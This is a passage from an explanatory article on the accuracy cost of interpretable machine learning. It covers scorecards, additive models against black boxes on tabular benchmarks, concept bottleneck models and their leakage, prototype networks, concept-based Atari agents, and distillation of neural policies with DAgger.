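and requires every number of points to be an integer in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The logistic loss is the usual loss for predicted probabilities, and it is especially high for confident predictions that turn out wrong. Integer problems with a curved loss are hard to solve, so RiskSLIM approximates the loss by flat planes that touch it from below. It solves the easier problem, adds a new plane at the solution and repeats. Because the planes never lie above the true loss, the easier problem provides a lower bound, and the best card found so far provides an upper bound. When the two meet, the card is provably optimal, as with GOSDT's trees. The search can take very long when there are many columns, especially if they are correlated.

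FasterRisk, from Rudin's group, gives up the proof to run faster. It first looks for a good model with ordinary decimal weights and at most k conditions, adding one condition at a time while keeping several promising candidates. It then swaps single conditions to collect a pool of models that are nearly as good. Finally, it multiplies each model's weights by various factors before rounding them, and divides the total by the same factor when it computes the probability. With a factor of 2.5, the weights above become 3.25, 1, 1 and 1, which round to 3, 1, 1 and 1. Someone to whom the three smaller conditions apply gets 3 points, and 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, the total of the original weights. The user can choose among several cards of similar quality, much as with TreeFARMS.

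A scorecard is the easiest of these models to use and the least flexible. On the bank's card, high debt adds 2 points whether or not the applicant has missed a payment, even if debt matters only for people who have. An analyst can add "high debt and a missed payment" as a separate condition, but she has to suspect the interaction first, and each added condition makes the search longer. The card also gives the same points for debts of 10% and 49% of income, but 2 more for a debt of 51%. Extra cut-offs would make these jumps smaller but the card longer.

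## How large is the accuracy gap on tabular data?

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM), which are interpretable, with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular data sets. They tuned both groups extensively, using 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each model on each data set. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

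Under a strict trade-off, a more interpretable model is always less accurate. A few data sets on which a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute that, even if GAMs lose by several points on others. The size of the gap on each data set therefore matters more than whether the trade-off is strict.

### Additive models against black boxes

*GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and smaller study by five of the same six researchers, reported individual gaps. It compared five kinds of GAM with six other models on twelve data sets. The seven classification tasks used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The best black box never led the best interpretable model by more than 0.012. On the five regression tasks, which predict a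 number, EBMs were the best interpretable models every time and the best of all models twice. The largest gap in typical error was 0.019.

That last figure, from a data set called Bike, is large in relative terms. The boosted model XGBoost had an error of 0.041 and the EBM had an error of 0.060, almost 50% higher. One of the two classification gaps of 0.012 was on airline data, where the best "interpretable" model was a network whose graphs Zschech and colleagues call hardly interpretable when there are many inputs. The GAMs with readable graphs were at least as far behind.

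*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports small differences in AUC on ten data sets from areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Four kinds of GAM had average AUCs within 0.2% of each other, and the EBM was among the best methods, level with XGBoost. However, the XGBoost trees had at most three layers of questions, and deeper trees might have done better.

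Other comparisons show larger gaps. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) reports results on six data sets for XGBoost and for NODE-GAM, a neural additive model, used here without terms for pairs of inputs. XGBoost was more accurate on five of them, by 3.6 and 4.9 points on two and by 1.3 points or less on the other three. It was 1.1 points less accurate on the sixth.

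The results in *NODE-GAM* (2021), the paper that introduced this model, suggest when such gaps appear. On data sets of ordinary size, the version with pairwise terms slightly outperformed unrestricted models. But on two of the paper's six data sets with more than 500,000 rows each, Higgs and Year, an unrestricted neural model beat every additive model by a wide margin, even those with pairwise terms. The paper suggests that three or more inputs may interact in these data. A GAM with pairwise terms leaves such effects out, but an unrestricted model may be able to estimate them from half a million rows.

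### Which interpretable models to include

The comparison by Billa and colleagues includes no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap, but it does show which interpretable models a fair comparison should include. On 137 data sets where the model predicts a number, EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a neural additive model called IGANN, and polynomial regression. Linear models and single trees did worse. A study whose only interpretable model is a linear regression will therefore tend to overstate the accuracy gap.

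On 79 binary classification data sets, EBMs did slightly better than the other methods, naive Bayes did badly, and the rest were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would do better from a data set's properties, such as its size and class balance. This worked for regression but not for classification, so a bank predicting loan defaults has to try several methods.

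GOSDT did slightly worse than ordinary greedy trees, although its trees were much smaller. Its performance also depended on class imbalance (how rare one of the two answers is). A likely reason is that it penalizes each leaf. Suppose that 50 of the bank's 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and that GOSDT minimizes the number of errors plus 10 for each leaf. A single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone makes 50 errors and scores 60. A two-leaf tree that catches 20 of the defaulters but raises 15 false alarms makes 45 errors and scores 65. GOSDT chooses the single leaf, even though it catches no defaulters and so has an F1 score of 0, compared with 0.47 for the two-leaf tree. With a penalty below 5 per leaf, GOSDT would choose the two-leaf tree.

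### Studies that find a trade-off

Obster and colleagues predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and new bike lanes. They trained most types of model in three versions, one with few parameters, one with many, and one with tuned settings, and ranked all the models from most to least interpretable. Among the interpretable models, the rank correlation between this ranking and the share of variation explained was 0.36, so less interpretable models tended to predict better. Among the black boxes, the correlation was −0.05. For the tuned versions alone, it was 0.38 among the interpretable models and 0.2 among the black boxes.

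Each step towards less readable models was associated with a gain of about 0.004 in the share of variation explained, so ten steps would add about four percentage points. This is good evidence that very simple models are less accurate on these data, which Rudin accepts, but it doesn't show that the best readable model is less accurate than a black box. The weak correlation among black boxes suggests that extra complexity adds little accuracy once a model is hard to read.

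*Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on predicting an Amazon review's star rating from its text. The data were 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, split equally among the five ratings, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models, from most to least interpretable on the paper's scale. Logistic regression and the neural network used weighted word counts as input.

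| Model | Phones | Office products | Automotive | Video games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER, a fixed list of words and rules | 28.8% | 31.9% | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| Logistic regression | 48.1% | 53.8% | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Small neural network | 48.8% | 54.6% | 48.1% | 51.6% |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 53.8% | 55.8% | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression with BERT's rating as an extra input | 53.7% | 59.0% | 54.6% | 54.3% |

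Atrey and colleagues find that accuracy generally rises as interpretability falls, but the relationship is weak and has many exceptions. The neural network was barely more accurate than logistic regression. BERT beat logistic regression by two to six points, but it had already been trained on other product reviews. VADER, at the interpretable end of the scale, was designed for social media posts, which may partly explain its poor result. Reviews also aren't tabular data. 

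Converting them to word counts produces a table but discards word order, which BERT can use.

### Recidivism and credit

The best-known case of a short model matching a black box's accuracy comes from data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years. Rudin's rule list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin treats the use of sex as optional. She reports that the list is about as accurate as the black box, COMPAS, which can use more than 130 factors.

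That tie alone is weak evidence about black boxes in general. An algorithm fitted the rule list to the Broward County records, whereas the makers of COMPAS built their score earlier and for wider use. A black box trained on the same records might have beaten both. The five-leaf tree that Boner and colleagues list for these data is stronger evidence because it matches black-box accuracy. COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, and much of the remaining error is probably label noise, which no model can remove.

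In the FICO competition on loan defaults, Rudin's team entered an interpretable model, although the organisers had asked for post hoc explanations. Rudin and colleagues later compared seven kinds of model, and the best was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the additive model with 11 columns, a difference of 15 applicants in 1,000. The gap is small, and it depends on the choice of black box, since the neural network did no better than the tree with seven leaves.

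### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons used random forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks as their black boxes. The strongest models for tables are now often tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once, usually on millions of artificial tables, to predict the missing answers in a table from the rows with known answers. The bank gives it the table of past borrowers and the new applicants, and the model makes predictions without further training. The bank fits no formula to its data, so the loan officer can't even ask for one. Each prediction depends on the network's weights and the whole table of borrowers.

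Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a continually updated benchmark. They kept only 51 of the 1,053 data sets they examined from earlier studies, removing duplicates, artificial data, poor-quality data and tables derived from images, among others. The benchmark launched with sixteen models, and they tried up to 201 settings for each one that needed tuning, including the EBM. In 2025, boosted trees were still strong contenders, and foundation models did best on small data sets. TabPFNv2, one of the leading foundation models, could handle at most 10,000 training rows.

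TabArena rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. The benchmark also reports improvability, the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each data set (evaluma, *Distance from the Best*). The following figures come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report.

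| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 11.0% |
| EXAONE-Tabular | 1747 | 9.0% |
| TabPFN-3-Thinking | 1748 | 8.9% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 7.0% |

A slower version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, ranked even higher. Other groups' models are close behind. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 1,676 for its own foundation model at the end of October 2026, which ranked it only eleventh among 99 methods.

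The gap between the best black boxes and interpretable models has probably widened, unless interpretable models have made comparable advances. TabPFN-3.5's report came out in September 2026, four months after TabPFN-3's, and the newer model is 235 points ahead, enough to beat the older one almost four times out of five. Cheng and colleagues improved their model with better artificial tables and a new way of combining columns, neither of which makes an EBM or a small tree more accurate.

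The change looks much smaller when measured in errors than in ratings. If the best model for a task makes 10 errors per 100 cases, a model with an improvability of 7% makes about 10.8 and one with an improvability of 11% makes about 11.2. This conversion is rough because TabArena averages over several measures of error, but it shows that a lead of 235 rating points can amount to a difference of less than one error per 100 cases.

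The lead over older methods seems larger on regression, where the model predicts a number, than on classification. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a score of 1,660 on the 38 classification data sets and 1,827 on the 13 regression data sets, each relative to the default forest. The regression score is uncertain, with a margin of 142 points below and 255 above. But Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern, with a score of 2,024 on regression, and Billa and colleagues also saw clearer differences between methods on regression. A bank that wants to predict the size of a loss may therefore give up more accuracy by using a readable model than one that only wants to predict whether a loan will default.

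### How the design of a comparison affects the gap

Elo scores and average ranks depend on how often a model wins and ignore the margin. In one hypothetical benchmark, a network beats a GAM by 0.1 points on all 50 data sets. In another, it wins by 8 points on 25 data sets and loses by 0.1 points on the other 25. The network gets a better Elo score and average rank in the first benchmark, although its average lead is much larger in the second.

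| Benchmark | GAM's errors per 100 | Network's errors per 100 | GAM's average rank | GAM's improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 narrow losses | 10.1 | 10.0 | 2 | 1% |
| 25 large losses | 18.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 22% |
| and 25 narrow wins | 10.0 | 10.1 | | |

By average rank, the GAM looks clearly worse than the network in the first benchmark and level with it in the second, even though the gap in error is negligible in the first and serious in the second. In a real comparison by Billa and colleagues, EBMs ranked significantly above symbolic regression, but the raw scores of the two methods did not differ significantly.

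Poor tuning on one side of a comparison can also create or hide an accuracy gap. In an earlier study, IGANN sometimes beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which allowed the EBM no pairwise terms. Zschech and colleagues left most of their models at default or recommended settings, and their neural additive model overfitted so badly that its curves were too jagged to read. Tuning might have made it both more accurate and more interpretable. It might also have improved the black-box models, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the small ones in that study.

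Small data sets make real gaps hard to detect. The smallest that Zschech and colleagues used has 205 rows. If a model is wrong on 15% of cases, its measured error on 205 cases typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, which could easily hide a true gap of 2 points. Many older results come from small tables like this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of benchmark data.

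Another reason small tables used to favour simple models was that complex models had too few examples to learn from. Foundation models weaken this advantage because they have already learned patterns from the artificial tables. Erickson and colleagues found them strongest on small data sets.

The accuracy gap also depends heavily on how the columns were prepared. Suppose the bank's table lists debt and income separately, and applicants become risky when their debt exceeds half their income. An ordinary decision tree needs many splits to approximate this diagonal boundary. If an analyst adds a column for debt as a share of income, one split is enough. A flexible black box can learn the boundary from the original two columns, so the new column helps it much less. The FICO data are an extreme example, because one of the 23 columns is already an outside estimate of the applicant's risk.

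Benchmarks with columns like these may understate the gap on raw data. But they may also overstate the gap a bank would face in practice because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, benchmark data sets aren't revised in response to what a first model reveals. At a bank, an officer who notices that a tree keeps comparing debts with incomes could suggest adding a column for their ratio.

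## What does it cost to make a network reason through human concepts?

The columns of a bank's table, such as debt and income, already mean something, but the individual numbers in a photograph do not describe anything in the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and almost all of them change if the camera moves slightly, although the picture still shows the same bird. A short decision tree could compare only a handful of these numbers with cut-offs. A person could follow its steps, but the comparisons would be meaningless and the predictions poor, even though recognising a bird is not a noisy problem.

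A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network, g, to turn an image into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wing" or "long beak". A second model, f, then computes the label from these scores alone. If f is simple, people can read it directly and see which concepts led to the label. They still can't see how g arrived at the scores, because g is a black box.

### Training a concept bottleneck

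Early models of this kind lost to ordinary neural networks on accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea with modern networks. They needed training images with both a label y and the true values of the concepts c₁ to c_k. The loss for one image x has two parts:

loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·[L₁(g₁(x), c₁) + … + L_k(g_k(x), c_k)]

The first part penalises a wrong label and the second penalises wrong concepts, with λ setting the balance between them.

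In an independent bottleneck, g learns to predict the concepts, f learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and researchers connect the two only after training. In a sequential bottleneck, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can give less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. A joint bottleneck trains both together on the full loss. The joint model behaves like an ordinary network when λ is close to zero, because wrong concepts then add almost nothing to the loss, and it approaches the sequential bottleneck as λ becomes very large.

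Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second was to identify the species of the bird in each photograph in CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Model | X-rays: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
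|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

"Concept Bottleneck Models" describes its bottlenecks as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary network. This is fair for x-rays, where the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottlenecks made between 2.4 and 6.8 more errors per 100 photographs than the ordinary network did. The bottlenecks probably compare better on x-rays because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade.

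People can also correct the concept scores in a bottleneck model. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck did best, since its f had learned from true concepts. Correcting a joint model with a very small λ made it slightly worse, because its scores did not match the concepts they were named after.

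The bottleneck can improve accuracy when new images differ from the training images. In another experiment, the researchers pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck.

### Incomplete concepts and leakage

Suppose the list records that a bird is black and has a black beak, but leaves out its size. Crows and ravens then have identical concepts. If the test set contains 50 of each, no f can name more than 50 of the 100 correctly, because it has to give them all the same answer. In general, the highest accuracy that the true concepts allow is

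sum over all combinations c of P(c) · max_y P(y | c)

since the best f picks the most common species for each combination. An ordinary network can also use the size of the bird in the photograph. The accuracy lost this way is approximation error, so more photographs would not recover it.

Many bottlenecks nevertheless seem to lose little accuracy. One reason is that their concept scores are usually probabilities, which can hold more information than a yes or a no. After joint training, the "black wing" score might be 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes", but the label predictor f can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.94. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where a predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the label Y than the true concept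 C does, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). In this example, the true concept is the same for both species, so it carries no information about which one is present, while the score carries one bit, enough to tell them apart every time.

Leakage makes a network look more accurate but makes its explanation worse. For example, if a birdwatcher saw a score of 0.91 for "black wing", agreed that the wing is black and changed the score to 1, the network's prediction would change from crow, which was correct, to raven.

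*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data whose concepts are unrelated to the labels. A model with soft scores was still highly accurate. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from useless concepts. The usual performance figures can fail to reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar concept and task accuracy but leak different amounts.

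### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Rounding the scores doesn't solve the problem on CUB, because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A network that recognises a crow by its head can therefore get "black wing" right even when the wings are hidden, and the 112 answers together identify the species.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much accuracy the concepts themselves support by training classifiers on a human annotator's record of each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because annotators made mistakes and a network may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no answers miss.

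They then limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They trained the scores on the concepts alone and measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from those scores.

| Area each score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
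| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Part of the decline is unrelated to leakage, because a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. But between the first two rows, concept accuracy falls by only 5 points while species accuracy falls by 29, so most of the species information in the unrestricted scores seems to come from outside the part of the bird that the concept names. Changing the network may also have had other effects, and Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the figures as an exact breakdown.

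Even the scores limited to 33-pixel patches were often based on the wrong part of the bird. When all photographs of a species shared one set of concept labels, scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time, and the network often used the head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training on separate labels for each photograph raised the 18% to 46%.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 73.75% accuracy on CUB with 112 concepts and 72.09% with 16. It calls its sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" because the species labels can't influence the concept scores. This prevents one kind of leakage, but the scores in the first row of the table also came from training on concepts alone.

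### Concept embeddings

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept a vector instead of a single score. From the image, the network computes one vector for the case where the concept is present, ĉ⁺, and one for the case where it is absent, ĉ⁻. It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

ĉ = p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻

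A person corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the researchers make such corrections at random so that f learns to respond to them. They report accuracy better than or competitive with that of networks trained without concepts, and present the method as a way to overcome the trade-off.

The accuracy comes with a loss of interpretability. With 112 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers each, the user sees 112 probabilities, but f uses 1,792 numbers. Both vectors also depend on the image, so the vector for "black wing" can differ between a crow and a raven even when p is exactly 1.

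Saralajew and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their concept embedding model named 76.9% of the species correctly, while a linear classifier that received only the displayed probabilities named 69.7%. When they trained on the annotations of individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, but the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, which a user would hardly notice.

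*Measuring What Matters* (2026) also found more leakage in concept embeddings than in a plain bottleneck, with scores of 0.098 and 0.052 in a single training run. A model that predicts the label directly from the image had the lowest score, 0.002, because it doesn't use its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons through its concepts.

### A channel beside the concepts

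A more open way to recover accuracy is to give f extra unnamed numbers, z, computed directly from the image. If the list of concepts omits size, z can supply it. But z can also duplicate the named concepts, and Koh and colleagues warned that a person could then no longer correct one concept cleanly. For example, she might change "black wing" to "brown wing" while z still indicated a black wing.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much a model relies on this channel. They replaced z with values that don't depend on the image and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. A score of 60% means the prediction changes for 40 images in 100. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on the channel. Adding a penalty to the loss whenever the original prediction and the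 one made with the replaced values disagreed reduced this reliance and made corrections more effective.

The problem can occur even when f is readable. In the extreme case, z is a single number that already encodes the label, and f is a short formula that copies it. The problem can also occur when the concepts are complete. In the hallway-light example, the positions of the two switches determine the answer, but a linear f can't compute exclusive-or from them, so it needs z to supply the interaction. A neural network in place of f could compute the answer without z, but nobody could read how it combines the switches. Debot and Marra conclude that making f simpler can make more of the decision depend on the unnamed channel.

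### Concepts proposed by language models

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts in the training images. Newer methods ask a language model to list features of each class, such as "striped fur" for tigers. A second model, trained on captioned images, then scores how well each phrase fits an image. People no longer have to label the images, but nobody has checked that the score for "striped fur" responds to stripes. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that such concepts may not match the human vocabulary, which makes them less reliable for experts who want to correct them.

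The names of the concepts may not affect accuracy at all. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that many of these models compute the concepts as weighted sums of a network's outputs, and the label as a weighted sum of the concepts. Suppose the network outputs two numbers, a and b, and the label depends on 2a. Adding the concept scores gives 2a if "striped fur" has the score a + b and "long tail" has a − b, but also if two nonsense words have the scores a + 2b and a − 2b. Tapli and colleagues used strings of random letters as concepts, and then terms from Roman law. Both kinds of bottleneck were more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

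They prevent f from undoing the first set of sums by putting a nonlinear step before the concepts. With this step, nonsense concepts reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points. Sensible concepts also reduced accuracy, but training f to imitate an unrestricted classifier recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%.

The table compares concept bottlenecks with a linear classifier on the same image network's full output. The first four rows, from Tapli and colleagues, use the nonlinear step and the imitation. The last three are from *V2C-CBM* (2025), which tested an older method called LaBo with concepts from the language model GPT-3.

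| Images | Image network | Concept bottleneck | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet100, concepts scored by SAIL | ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet100, concepts scored by SigLIP | ResNet-50 | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet100, concepts scored by SigLIP | Perception Encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| CUB birds | CLIP | 81.9% | 84.5% |
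| Textures | CLIP | 76.9% | 81.5% |

Networks that reason through human concepts are 0 to 12 points less accurate than standard ones. On ImageNet100 with ResNet-50, the gap shrinks from about 6 points to 1 when a different model scores the same kind of concepts, which means that poor scoring caused much of the loss in the weaker version. However, the near-ties are less impressive than they look. Tapli and colleagues argue that every such comparison should include a test with irrelevant concepts, and say their own distilled models still need checking for leakage.

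Another approach finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of unnamed patterns found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input by a few active units from a large pool. The algorithm repeatedly looks for examples on which the bottleneck and a black-box teacher disagree most, and adds the pattern that best explains the difference. Stammer and colleagues report accuracy close to the teacher's on six image and two text data sets, with far fewer concepts than other methods that need no annotation. However, users can't choose the vocabulary and have to trust names assigned afterwards. Stammer and colleagues want a person to check these names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

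### Prototype networks

Some features of an image are easier to point to than to name. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others published a prototype network that justifies its classification of a bird by showing which parts of the image look like parts of training photographs. The network stores prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training image. For a new image, it computes how similar each patch is to each prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. It then scores each species with a weighted sum of these similarities. On the CUB bird dataset, the prototype networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes.

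The explanation only works if people also see the matched patches as similar. The network compares its own internal descriptions of the patches, and two patches with similar descriptions may look quite different to a person. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that specially designed noise or even ordinary JPEG compression could lead such a network to make matches that no person would understand. A year later, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of the matched patches, and their ratings often differed from the network's. Participants also tended to trust predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. The location of a match can also be misleading, because a position in a deep network's internal map need not correspond to the same position in the image, as Saralajew and colleagues note.

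### Objects and relations in Atari games

Policies for video games also start from pixels, but they often need relations between objects, such as how far the ball is above the paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents with two bottlenecks in a row. The first turns the screen into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. The second uses fixed formulas to calculate distances, speeds and similar relations from that list. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers then train a decision tree to imitate it.

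They compared these agents with an ordinary deep network on nine Atari games. In the guided version, they also removed concepts they considered irrelevant and added their own rewards for some games.

| Game | Concept agent | Guided concept agent | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
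| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

Delfosse and colleagues' unguided agent matched or beat the deep network on every game except Freeway, where it was slightly behind. It is a fairer comparison than their guided agent because it had no extra rewards. The guided agent was 21 points worse than the deep network at Boxing, so their claim that their agents do at least as well on every game isn't quite right.

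The deep network was a weak baseline on some games, though. On an older version of the game software, the same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix. The concept agents also had a large advantage, because they got their list of objects almost without error from the game's memory instead of finding them on the screen. Their scores are therefore little evidence of how much performance is lost when concepts must be extracted from pixels. When the researchers simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents that still used the small neural network learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. The list also leaves out concepts that some games need but that aren't objects, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

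The bottleneck proved most useful in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the unguided agent positioned its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the concept agent and the deep network dropped to the level of random play. Nobody had noticed this shortcut in the deep network. Post hoc maps of the important parts of the screen had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed reasonable.

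To fix the concept agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent, and it scored 17.5 on the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the agent that used the shortcut.

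## How much return is lost when a neural policy is distilled?

Distillation means fitting a simpler model to a trained network's choices. Researchers used it to make the decision tree that revealed the Pong shortcut. It is a common way to get a readable policy, because trees are hard to train by trial and error. If the tree replaces the network, users can read the rule that makes the decisions, but the return may be lower.

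### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of distillation. It records the states the neural network (the teacher) visits and the action it takes in each, then trains a simpler model (the student) on these pairs by supervised learning.

In the corridor with the charging dock, if the teacher starts on square 2 and always goes right, the recordings cover squares 2, 3 and 4 but not square 1. A student that slips to square 1 has learned nothing about what to do there. If it chooses "left", it pushes against the wall and loses 1 point per move until the episode ends.

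Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose each of the T steps in an episode costs between 0 and 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of the states the teacher visits. Then

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the lost return can be as high as εT² = 100, so the student may fail at every step. A classifier with the same error rate makes one mistake in 100 cases. The loss grows with the square of T because the student makes about εT mistakes per episode, and each can spoil up to T steps.

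In the worst case, the student always errs on the first of 100 steps and never on the other 99. It disagrees with the teacher on 1% of states, but if the first mistake is fatal, it loses the whole episode. Evenly spread errors do less harm. A student that has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and never recovers, spends about 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which each prediction builds on the previous one, and its formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

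### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed to let the student go astray during training and to ask the teacher what it would have done there. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The teacher plays some episodes, and the algorithm records each state with the teacher's action.
2. It fits a student to these pairs.
3. The student plays, and the algorithm records the states it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.
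4. The teacher labels each of these states with the action it would have taken.
5. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new student.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 many times and keeps the student that does best in a final test.

When a student first slips to square 1 in the corridor, the method adds that square to the data with the label "right". A trained network can label as many states as computing time allows, whereas a human teacher would soon tire.

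DAgger is guaranteed to produce a student that loses at most uεT plus a constant in return over T steps, compared with the teacher. Here ε is the error on states that the students reach, and u is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over right after it.

| Method | Bound on extra cost | With ε = 0.01 and T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | εT² | 100 |
| DAgger, a mistake costs one step (u = 1) | εT | 1 |
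| DAgger, a mistake costs ten steps (u = 10) | 10εT | 10 |
| DAgger, a mistake ruins the episode (u = T) | εT² | 100 |

So DAgger's advantage depends on whether mistakes can be repaired. The proof also assumes enough rounds of training and a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point.

The two values of ε can differ, which matters for interpretable students. A small tree might agree with the teacher on 99% of the states the teacher visits but on only 95% of the much more varied states that DAgger collects. With u = 1, the bound is then 5 instead of 1. More rounds of DAgger won't lower the bound if no tree of that size can agree with the teacher more often on those states.

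### VIPER

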